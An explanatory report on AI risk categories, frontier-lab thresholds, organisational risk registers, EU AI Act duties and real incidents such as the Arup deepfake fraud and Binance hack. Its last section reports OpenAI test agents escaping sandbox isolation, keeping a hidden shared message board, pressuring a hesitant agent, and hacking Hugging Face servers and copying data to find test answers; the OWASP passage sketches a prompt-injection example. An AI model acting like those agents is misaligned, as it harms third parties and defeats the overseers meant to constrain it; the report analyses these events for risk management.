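Anthropic's commitments have changed more than its categories. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of development.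 But every developer can make that argument, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to delay, if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

### The split over persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. It now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Persuasion arguably fits several of these criteria poorly, since people have always manipulated one another and the effects are hard to measure outside a laboratory.

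OpenAI gave a more specific reason in 2026, arguing that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring after release and other system-level measures rather than by testing the model beforehand.

In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a critical level for harmful manipulation, which it described as part of an effort to stay ahead of emerging risks (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The company told Axios that it had developed new tests for this, including some with human participants.

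Google DeepMind (2026) later described how such a test works. Researchers randomly assign people to a model with explicit steering, a model without it, or a comparison without AI. As in other persuasion experiments, they compare people's attitudes before and after, and they also look for changes in behaviour. They measure *efficacy*, whether the model succeeds in influencing people, and *propensity*, how readily it resorts to manipulation. If a model is persuasive but rarely manipulates unless told to, the main worry is misuse. If it often tries to manipulate people but fails, a more capable successor might succeed.

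OpenAI's argument is fairly strong for influence operations, because a test before release can't measure their reach. But monitoring starts only once the model is in use, and OpenAI can't monitor stolen copies. Monitoring would probably also miss a single conversation that misled a minister.

Google's threshold is also hard to apply because it requires additional harm at "severe scale" but gives no figure. Google calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Because the threshold concerns misuse, it doesn't clearly cover a companion app that makes people dependent without anyone intending it.

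The companies' documents have since become more similar. OpenAI's framework for regulators includes harmful manipulation, though without tiers. When Anthropic announced its own compliance framework in December 2025, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, its list also included harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). The EU Code is the most likely reason, since its signatories must always assess manipulation, while California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves it out. Anthropic seems to have limited enthusiasm for the category, since manipulation is not among the four risk categories in its June 2026 proposal for regulation (Anthropic, 2026).

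Naming a risk may not be enough to satisfy the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises Measure 4.1 as requiring clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk a signatory identifies. OpenAI's short passage on manipulation contains no thresholds.

### What benchmarks cover

Developers also report scores on public *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions that make models easy to compare. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such questions address the capabilities and propensities (tendencies) listed in the EU Code.

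Researchers collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks and had a language model match each one to the Code's lists. They checked the model's matches against 597 questions labelled by human experts. On average, 61.6% of each benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The benchmarks contained no questions on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, all of which matter for loss of control.

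The result applies more to popular benchmarks than to everything developers test. Prandi and colleagues chose mostly tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness and bias, and one benchmark, MMLU, supplied 59% of the questions. They left out coding benchmarks and a set of biosecurity tests that OpenAI and Anthropic both used. Multiple-choice questions also wouldn't show much about whether a model can escape oversight, because testers have to give the model a task, tools and a chance to escape to find that out.

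Newer evaluations, most of which developers design or commission, have filled part of the gap. Google assesses whether models can get around basic oversight, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing and on whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI and Anthropic have thresholds for automated AI research, but none of the three companies' main frameworks has a separate threshold for self-replication. Outsiders also can't easily repeat tests that a company keeps private.

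Tests also don't always give a clear answer. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

### Why job losses have no threshold

The frameworks have no thresholds for job losses or declining human autonomy, the risks that the *International AI Safety Report* classifies as systemic. These risks depend on how widely people use AI, which no test of a single model can measure. Two customer service models with identical test scores could have very different effects on employment if 50 firms used one and 50,000 used the other. Withdrawing the more popular model might also save few jobs, because its customers could switch to a competitor.

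Thresholds for AI research come closest to measuring the effects of use. Google's lower critical level applies when a model *has been used* to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. One of Anthropic's criteria is that the rate of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a year at the doubled rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

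A company can apply such a threshold because it can observe its own researchers. It has no comparable view of the labour market.

### Who owns a risk

A threshold is of little use unless someone is responsible for acting on it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises Measure 4.2 of the Code as tying decisions on whether to develop, release or use a model to whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Commitment 8 covers who is responsible, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four responsibilities that a provider must assign. The examples below show how a provider might divide them for cyber offence.

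| Responsibility | Possible holder | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee | Asks whether the process for assessing cyber risk works |
| Ownership | The executive in charge of the model | Makes sure the safeguards are in place before release |
| Support and monitoring | A central risk team | Helps with the assessment and tracks new evidence |
| Assurance | Internal or external auditors | Check independently that the safeguards work |

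Separating these jobs matters because an executive with a launch date to meet has a reason to judge the safeguards adequate. The Code also requires providers to give enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible, and to promote a healthy risk culture. The European Commission's report concentrates on the division of responsibilities, which it describes as the area most in need of clarification.

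Anthropic's policy is the most specific of the three about who holds which powers. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the trust. The officer also receives reports that the company has broken its policy. Because this could create a conflict of interest, staff can report to someone else. OpenAI gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes.

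Google says it has clearly allocated responsibilities "across all levels of the organization", but its framework doesn't say who holds them. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### Forecasting the next tier

Safeguards can take longer to build than a model takes to train, so developers also need to predict when their models will reach the next threshold. METR's template includes estimated dates for higher risk tiers. Another proposal would combine several developers' estimates into a shared forecast. Governments and software companies could then prepare for a new capability without learning any one developer's release plans.

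A combined forecast can be more alarming than the individual ones. Suppose three developers each see a 30% chance of reaching a given cyber tier within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one reaches it is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. The true figure would probably be lower, because developers use similar methods and tend to succeed or fail together, but it could not be below 30%. For someone defending a hospital network, when the first developer reaches the tier matters more than the average date.

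Averaging forecasts from OpenAI and Google would not be useful at present, because the companies define their cyber tiers differently. OpenAI's middle tier describes substantial help to small organisations, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google's only critical level for cyber describes enough help with "high impact" attacks to cause additional harm at severe scale. A model could reach one level without reaching the other, so an average of the two companies' dates would not predict when a model will reach either.

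## Which of these risks does an organisation that uses AI face?

Organisations that use AI are more likely to lose money to a scammer using a cloned voice, or to compensate a customer whom their own chatbot misled, than to face questions about whether a model can help to design a virus, which most will never test. Many track the likelier risks in a risk register, with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a control for each. The categories in official reports don't transfer directly to a register, because they cover harm to society rather than harm to the organisation.

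The same change can be a risk to society and a gain for the organisation. Suppose a firm replaces ten translators with AI and saves €300,000 a year. The International AI Safety Report would treat the lost jobs as part of a systemic risk, but the firm's accounts would show a gain. Biological weapons appear in every public scheme, but a furniture shop would have little reason to include them in its risk register. Fraud against a single company barely matters in a national assessment, but it could bankrupt the company.

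### Four positions an organisation can be in

An organisation can be the target of other people's AI, cause harm through its own AI, depend on a supplier's AI, or employ people who rely on AI. Many organisations are in all four positions. The table gives an example for each position and risk category. "Systemic risk" here covers both the effects of widespread AI use and failures that spread between organisations, since either could cause a loss.

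| Position | Misuse | Malfunction | Systemic risk | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target of others' AI | A criminal clones a director's voice to order a payment | A search engine's AI summary makes a false claim about the firm | AI makes applying for jobs so easy that the firm can't read all the applications | Automated accounts persuade customers that a product is unsafe |
| Source of harm through its own AI | A customer uses the firm's image generator to make sexual images of a neighbour | The firm's chatbot invents a refund policy | The firm and its competitors all stop hiring beginners | A sales chatbot pressures customers by inventing a deadline |
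| Dependant on a supplier | Hackers break into the supplier and steal the firm's data | A model update makes the firm's invoice software misread dates | One outage stops the firm and its main competitors on the same day | The supplier's assistant quietly steers staff towards the supplier's other products |
| Employer whose staff rely on AI | An employee forges receipts with AI | An analyst copies an invented figure into a bid | Staff across the industry forget how to do the work without AI | A flattering assistant encourages a manager to go ahead with a bad deal |

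An organisation's position largely determines what it can do about a risk. A target of fraud can change its own rules for approving payments, but not the fraudster's software. A firm whose chatbot causes harm can correct the chatbot or switch it off. A firm that depends on a supplier can rely on its contract and any backup it has arranged, and an employer can decide which work needs a human check. Developers' controls, such as capability thresholds, help all these organisations indirectly, but the developers' customers rarely have a say in them.

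### The video call at Arup

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a "confidential transaction". It appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain, according to Dezeen. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first but put the doubts aside and joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was fake. Police said the fraudsters had used video and audio from YouTube to imitate real people, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024).

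The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts, and discovered the fraud after raising the matter with headquarters. Hong Kong's police had never seen a fake video conference in such a scheme, the South China Morning Post reported.

Arup said that "none of our internal systems were compromised", MyJoyOnline reported. Better computer security would therefore probably not have helped, because the fraudsters deceived a person. Training staff to spot fakes may not help much either, because listeners in experiments often mistake cloned voices for real ones. Ringing the supposed sender back on a number from the company directory is more promising, because it works however good the fake is. The transfers averaged about US$1.7 million each, so a limit on payments to unfamiliar accounts could also have reduced the loss, even if the first payment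 had gone through.

Arup, which has more than 18,000 employees, said the fraud had not affected its financial stability. The same theft would have destroyed many smaller firms. A public scheme that sorts risks by cause would put both cases in the same category, but an organisation's own risk register has to record how large a loss the organisation can survive.

### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor, but North Korea denies this. Binance published an incident report five days later. The table is based on the summaries in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026).

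| Date in 2026 | What happened | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer clicked a malicious advert and installed a tampered developer tool | The engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool |
| September | A fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware | None confirmed |
| 20 October | The attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over two wallet developers' systems | Binance's own tool helped the attackers |
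| 29 October | The attackers used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers | None reported |

Within four minutes the attackers emptied five internet-connected wallets of 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. They then took bitcoin and other currencies. By 3 November, recovery efforts had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses.

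Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new part of the hack was the use of Binance's own AI. The other steps used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter, a malicious file and an overly broad permission, and "none of it required a model".

The timeline supports Segal better than it supports Landymore's headline, which blames *vibe coding* (letting AI write software from plain-language instructions). Binance noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. The attackers still had information about who worked on the wallets, which helped them choose their next target, but they could have got it through any fake developer tool.

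A new step isn't necessarily important, however. If ordinary malware would also have got the attackers into the two developers' systems, the AI tool may only have saved them time. Researchers ask a similar question about uplift, but here the AI belonged to the victim. An internal AI tool that can reach sensitive systems needs its own entry in the risk register, because whoever takes over an employee's computer may be able to use every tool that the employee can.

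Segal's company sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so one might expect a recommendation to buy such software. Instead, Segal suggests running unfamiliar code on a disposable *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Segal also wants employers to promise in advance not to punish staff who report an infection they picked up while looking for another job. Without that promise, employees have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the infection reveals that they want to leave. (Segal did not suggest that this had happened at Binance.)

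### Who answers for a chatbot?

Arup and Binance were mainly victims. Courts have also had to decide what happens when an organisation's own AI misleads someone else. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as explained on a page linked from the chatbot's answer.

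Moffatt's claim was for *negligent misrepresentation*, which meant showing that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that relying on the statement was reasonable and caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

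Moffatt received C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. That is a small sum for an airline, but a chatbot can repeat the same mistake to everyone who asks. Damages for 10,000 claims of the same size would exceed C$6.5 million.

The decision is a limited guide to other cases. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so the ruling doesn't establish whether the chatbot used generative AI. The airline also relied on its contract terms without producing the relevant part of the contract. A company that produced clear terms might have a better defence.

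The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result on 12 May 2026. A chatbot run by Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify's website had advertised that some current or former staff were specialists but had never claimed this about the directors, according to the copy of the judgment from the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW. A firm that checked only its published pages would therefore have missed the false claim.

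The German case concerned unfair competition, and the court ordered Aesthetify to stop the false claims. Under that approach, a firm can lose a case without proof that a customer lost money. The court allowed an appeal because the question was new.

A chatbot or AI summary can also harm people who have never used it. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, held Google directly liable for untrue statements about companies in its search engine's AI overviews. The court regarded the overviews as Google's own content, so Google couldn't rely on the legal protection available for ordinary search results. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected Google's argument that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

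DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may effectively be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. The Canadian decision doesn't go that far, because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care. But the tribunal did not explain what care would have been enough, so a cautious company might plan as if liability were strict.

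California's AB 316 prevents defendants from using the common defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the AI caused it, and whether someone else was partly at fault. Depending on its contract, a firm might recover some of its losses from the chatbot's supplier, but the customer can usually sue the firm first.

### A risk register for an invented firm

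A hypothetical Irish online furniture retailer has 400 employees, annual sales of €80 million and a profit of €1.6 million. It uses AI to answer customers' questions, forecast demand and sort job applications. Its programmers also have an AI agent that can change the website. The register below shows five of the firm's risks. The likelihoods and losses are invented and apply before the firm introduces the controls.

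| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Expected yearly loss | Owner | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fake voice or video call orders a payment | 3% | €600,000 | €18,000 | Finance director | Call back on a known number; require two approvals |
| The chatbot gives wrong refund terms | 40% | €30,000 | €12,000 | Head of customer service | Use approved wording for refunds; test it weekly |
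| An attacker hijacks the programmers' agent and steals customer data | 2% | €2,000,000 | €40,000 | Head of IT security | Restrict the agent's access; require human approval for risky actions |
| The AI supplier fails during the January sales | 10% | €150,000 | €15,000 | Operations director | Train staff to take over; rehearse twice a year |
| Buyers trust a wrong demand forecast | 15% | €80,000 | €12,000 | Head of purchasing | Check large orders against past sales |

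The five expected losses add up to €97,000 a year. The chatbot error is by far the most likely event, but the hijacked agent has the highest expected loss and could cost more than a year's profit.

Suppose restricting the agent's access would cost €30,000 a year and cut the risk of a €2 million loss from 2% to 1%. The expected saving is €20,000, so the control loses money on average. The board might still pay for it, because a loss that large could threaten the company's survival.

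Real firms would also struggle to estimate the percentages, because there are no reliable figures on how often AI-related crime occurs. But they can check how much a wrong guess would matter. If the chance of payment fraud were 9% instead of 3%, its expected loss would be €54,000 and it would move to the top of the list. So the finance director should spend more time on the fraud estimate than on whether the forecast risk is 15% or 16%.

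Risks in separate rows can also share a cause. The retailer may buy its chatbot, forecasting software and programming agent from three companies that all use the same underlying model. An outage of that model could stop all three at once, and switching to another chatbot vendor that used the same model wouldn't help. To limit such failures, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to record their technology suppliers and consider whether they depend too heavily on any of them. A furniture retailer has no such duty, but it could ask each vendor which model the product uses.

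### What insurance may not cover

Insurance is another common control, but insurers have started to exclude some AI risks. In the United States, standard wording that removes generative AI from commercial general liability (CGL) policies has been available since January 2026, according to *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026). The wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the international standards body also called ISO. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that thousands of policies included the wording by September, but that figure doesn't show what share of businesses the exclusion affects.

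General liability insurance mainly covers injury to other people, damage to their property and certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Suppose an American furniture retailer's chatbot gives a customer incorrect instructions for fixing a wardrobe to a wall, the customer follows them, and the wardrobe falls on a child. The retailer might expect its policy to cover the claim, as it would if an employee had given the same advice. If the policy has the exclusion, the retailer might have to pay the claim itself. The exclusion probably wouldn't matter for a fraud like Arup's, because firms usually insure against theft under crime or cyber policies.

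Insurance policies that don't mention AI could also lead to disputes over cyber, professional liability and third-party claims, according to a report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Doyle has an interest in keeping AI insurable because brokers earn money by arranging cover. His concern is still reasonable, because AI is now part of so much ordinary software that an insurer and its customer could easily disagree about whether it caused a loss.

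Classification can therefore affect whether the insurer pays. If an employee used AI to draft faulty safety instructions and then edited them, the insurer could call the accident an AI loss while the firm called it human error. The cause-based schemes allow both labels, but a claims department has to choose one. The firm should ask its insurer about specific cases, such as the falling wardrobe, before relying on insurance as a control.

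### Harms that stay off the register

The retailer's register has no entry for its tool that sorts job applications. If the tool unfairly rejects 30 women a year and each loses an opportunity worth €3,000, the harm totals €90,000 a year, almost as much as the expected loss from all five entries combined. The rejected women bear all of this harm, and the retailer may never find out whom it should have hired.

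Discrimination law can put the harm on the register, though usually at a different value. If the retailer estimates a 5% chance each year of a successful claim that costs €200,000, the expected annual loss is €10,000, a ninth of the harm to the applicants. Because the register now records the risk of getting caught, the retailer could reduce that risk either by making the tool fairer or by making the unfairness harder to detect. A law that requires testing and record-keeping makes the second option harder.

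| Harm to others | Who bears it | What could put it on the register |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool discriminates | Applicants | Discrimination law and the AI Act |
| A chatbot misleads people | Customers | Consumer and negligence law |
| Attackers steal personal data | Customers | Data protection law and compensation claims |
| Many firms stop hiring beginners | Young jobseekers | Usually nothing, unless the firm later lacks experienced staff |
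| More firms depend on the same few suppliers | Other businesses and the public | Rules for critical suppliers, mainly in finance |
| Running AI uses electricity and water | The public | Prices, or reporting rules for some large companies |

Harm to others can also hurt the firm through bad publicity. This effect is strongest for vivid cases with a recognisable victim, such as an abusive chatbot message, and weaker for a slow decline in junior hiring. The harms that the International AI Safety Report calls systemic are therefore among the least likely to appear on a company's risk register. Each firm contributes only a little to them, and a firm that held back alone would lose out while barely changing the overall trend.

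A board can still record such harms, perhaps in a separate list of effects on other people. That would at least stop readers from assuming that no financial loss means no harm. But it wouldn't give managers the same reason to act as a financial loss would, unless the board also made someone responsible for reducing the harms.

### What deployers owe under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives deployers legal duties, so some harms to others also belong on an organisation's risk register. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts job applications as high-risk, along with credit scoring and exam marking, so the retailer has many more duties for its hiring tool than for its demand forecasts.

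Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
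- tell employees before using such a system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using an AI system. These include public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The retailer using the hiring tool isn't in any of these groups, so it could meet its duties without making that assessment.

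In 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the AI Act and postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, partly because technical standards were late. Discrimination and data protection law continue to apply.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets out the text Parliament adopted in June, also explains a change to the duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The lawmakers considered the stricter duty unsuitable for some organisations and especially burdensome for small ones. For the retailer, offering suitable training now matters more than proving what each employee has learned, though it will still lose just as much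 money if a buyer trusts a wrong forecast.

Another amendment makes it easier to look for bias. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to other kinds of AI, with the same safeguards. The retailer could use data on ethnic origin to test its hiring tool for bias if this was strictly necessary, but the amendment does not require it to do so.

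The package also added a ban, effective from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. A deployer breaks it only by using AI for the purpose of making such material. If the retailer's marketing team used a poorly protected image generator for sofa adverts, it would not break the ban, even if the generator produced a prohibited image by accident. An employee who bypassed a well-protected generator's safeguards to make such an image could break it. The provider has a wider duty to build in reasonable safeguards, so its intent matters much less.

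Deployers must also comply with the other bans, including the one on manipulative AI. They must disclose deepfakes they publish, with some exceptions, such as lighter rules for artistic work. An organisation can also take on a provider's heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or modifies one substantially. A retailer that buys a hiring tool, rebrands it and offers it to other shops may take on these duties without realising it.

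### What NIST, ISO and OWASP add

Voluntary frameworks can help an organisation find risks that it has not learned about from the law or its own experience. Three widely used frameworks work at different levels, as the example of the retailer's chatbot illustrates.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework gives the retailer a sequence of questions to work through. Under *govern*, the retailer decides who is responsible for the chatbot and who may switch it off. Under *map*, it works out who uses the chatbot and whom a wrong answer could hurt. It then *measures* how often the chatbot gets refund terms wrong, and *manages* the result by correcting the chatbot, restricting it to simpler questions or accepting the errors. The framework covers harm to people, organisations and wider ecosystems, so a retailer that follows it would consider harm to rejected job applicants even if it expected no lawsuit.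 The retailer can then check for gaps using NIST's separate list of 12 generative AI risks. But the framework doesn't specify how many wrong answers are too many, and nobody checks whether companies that claim to follow it do so.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess its risks, choose controls, review how well they work and correct problems. It must also compare its controls with a reference list and justify leaving any out. Separately from the risks to itself, it must assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. This second assessment is the nearest equivalent to a register of harm to others.

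Independent auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, which gives customers and business partners some assurance that the routines exist. The certificate covers the management system, not the accuracy of any particular chatbot, so a certified retailer could have a good procedure for recording wrong answers while its chatbot still gives many of them. For a firm with one simple chatbot, the cost of certification may outweigh the benefit.

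OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. This list is the most technical of the three. The first item in the 2025 edition is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads. For example, a customer could send the retailer a complaint with an invisible instruction for the AI assistant to forward other customers' addresses. The list also covers weaknesses in suppliers' components, leaks of sensitive information, false answers and uncontrolled use that runs up large bills.

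Another item, *excessive agency*, concerns AI tools with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. It is the item most relevant to the theft from Binance, and it explains the control that the retailer's register lists for the hijacked agent. If the agent never needs customer records, removing its access to them protects the records even from an attacker who controls a programmer's computer.

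OWASP's list would have been of little use to Arup, because the fraudsters didn't attack an application that Arup had built. The list also doesn't cover a company's decision to replace its junior staff. An organisation that leaves AI risk entirely to a security team guided only by this list is therefore likely to overlook payment fraud by video call and most of the harm it might do to other people.

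## Do the categories hold up when applied to real incidents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test. Nobody planned the break-in, unlike the thefts from Arup and Binance, which criminals planned. The case is hard to classify in any scheme that sorts risks by cause, because it was a cyberattack to the victim and a malfunction to the developer.

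### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the models without the full safeguards of its public products to find out the most they could do. The main model was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and stop them communicating with one another.

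The agents got around both restrictions. During training in May, some had begun to leave notes in a shared internal service, which became an unofficial message board. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July didn't know about the board. They closed several weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the board, but the agents had set up another by 8 July.

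OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents looked for solutions on other companies' systems. From 11 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data. Most of these agents already had the correct answer, but they had read that the grading software would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

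Some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and staff linked it to the break-in the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) treats that delay of about a week as one of the main findings, since a similar attack on a bank or hospital could do far more damage in the same time.

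### One break-in, seven schemes

The table shows where the incident fits best in each of the main schemes.

| Scheme | Best fit | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | It lists cyberattacks under malicious use, but nobody meant to attack Hugging Face |
| EU Code of Practice | Cyber offence and loss of control | The main model was never on the market |
| NIST Profile | Information security | NIST's suggested heading for this risk is misuse |
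| California and New York | Below the threshold for a catastrophe | The agents acted without human oversight, but nobody reported deaths or a billion-dollar loss |
| UN panel | Security | The same heading covers attacks that people order |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Inherent or application risk | The fault lay partly in the model and partly in how OpenAI ran the test |
| OECD | Incident | The type of harm is debatable |

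An automated monitor at the OECD classified the event in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) as a malfunction that disrupted critical infrastructure, a term that overstates the role of a site for sharing models. A week later the monitor added *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (OECD, 2026), apparently about the same event. This second entry reports that the agents breached four other platforms, whereas OpenAI (2026) described access to four accounts on four services. Anyone counting the entries would therefore record two incidents, the second larger than the first.

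The victim's account shows how much a classification depends on when someone makes it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the usual response to an intrusion: the company closed the weakness, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. The company found that, unlike in earlier cases, an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish. It didn't know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

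Both guesses imply misuse. A careful analyst would therefore have recorded misuse by unknown people on 16 July and changed the entry to malfunction on 21 July, when OpenAI came forward. The servers needed the same repairs either way, but the new label mattered for preventing a repeat, because there was no criminal to catch and the faults to correct were at OpenAI.

Hugging Face also ran into the dual-use problem as a defender. Its staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, but commercial models refused because the log was full of attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers.

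Even among people who agree the incident was a malfunction, the diagnosis has shifted. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters describes first seeing it as a textbook case of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well. After OpenAI staff gave a conference talk in August, Küsters concluded that reward hacking explained the agents' motive but not what followed. The agents had pooled their discoveries, and OpenAI had removed the message board without preventing its return.

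Küsters also concluded that OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning had failed to catch the problem, and that such monitoring offers little practical protection. But OpenAI later reported that those monitors were not running on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its monitoring. A label such as "malfunction" covers both a missing safeguard and a failed one, even though they call for different repairs.

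The AI Office has questioned OpenAI about the incident, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers it. Küsters argues that it probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to models already on the market. If Küsters is right, the exemption covers the stage when developers run their most dangerous tests, often with safeguards switched off. Aviation has no such gap, because independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

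### Did OpenAI lose control?

Three official definitions of loss of control give three different answers.

| Document | When control is lost | Did this happen in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | No |
| UN panel's September brief | Humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Probably, for several days |
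| EU Code of Practice | Humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | It depends how one reads "or" |

The incident was at most a near miss under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which depends on whether people can recover. OpenAI regained control within days of the alarm. It stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the main model. Delays to later training were expensive, but hardly the extreme cost that the definition describes.

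The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI asks whether control is reliable, so a temporary failure can count as loss of control. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) announced the panel's brief on the incident. OpenAI had tried to constrain the agents by isolating them, but it is hard to call that constraint reliable, because they escaped and then escaped again after OpenAI repaired the system.

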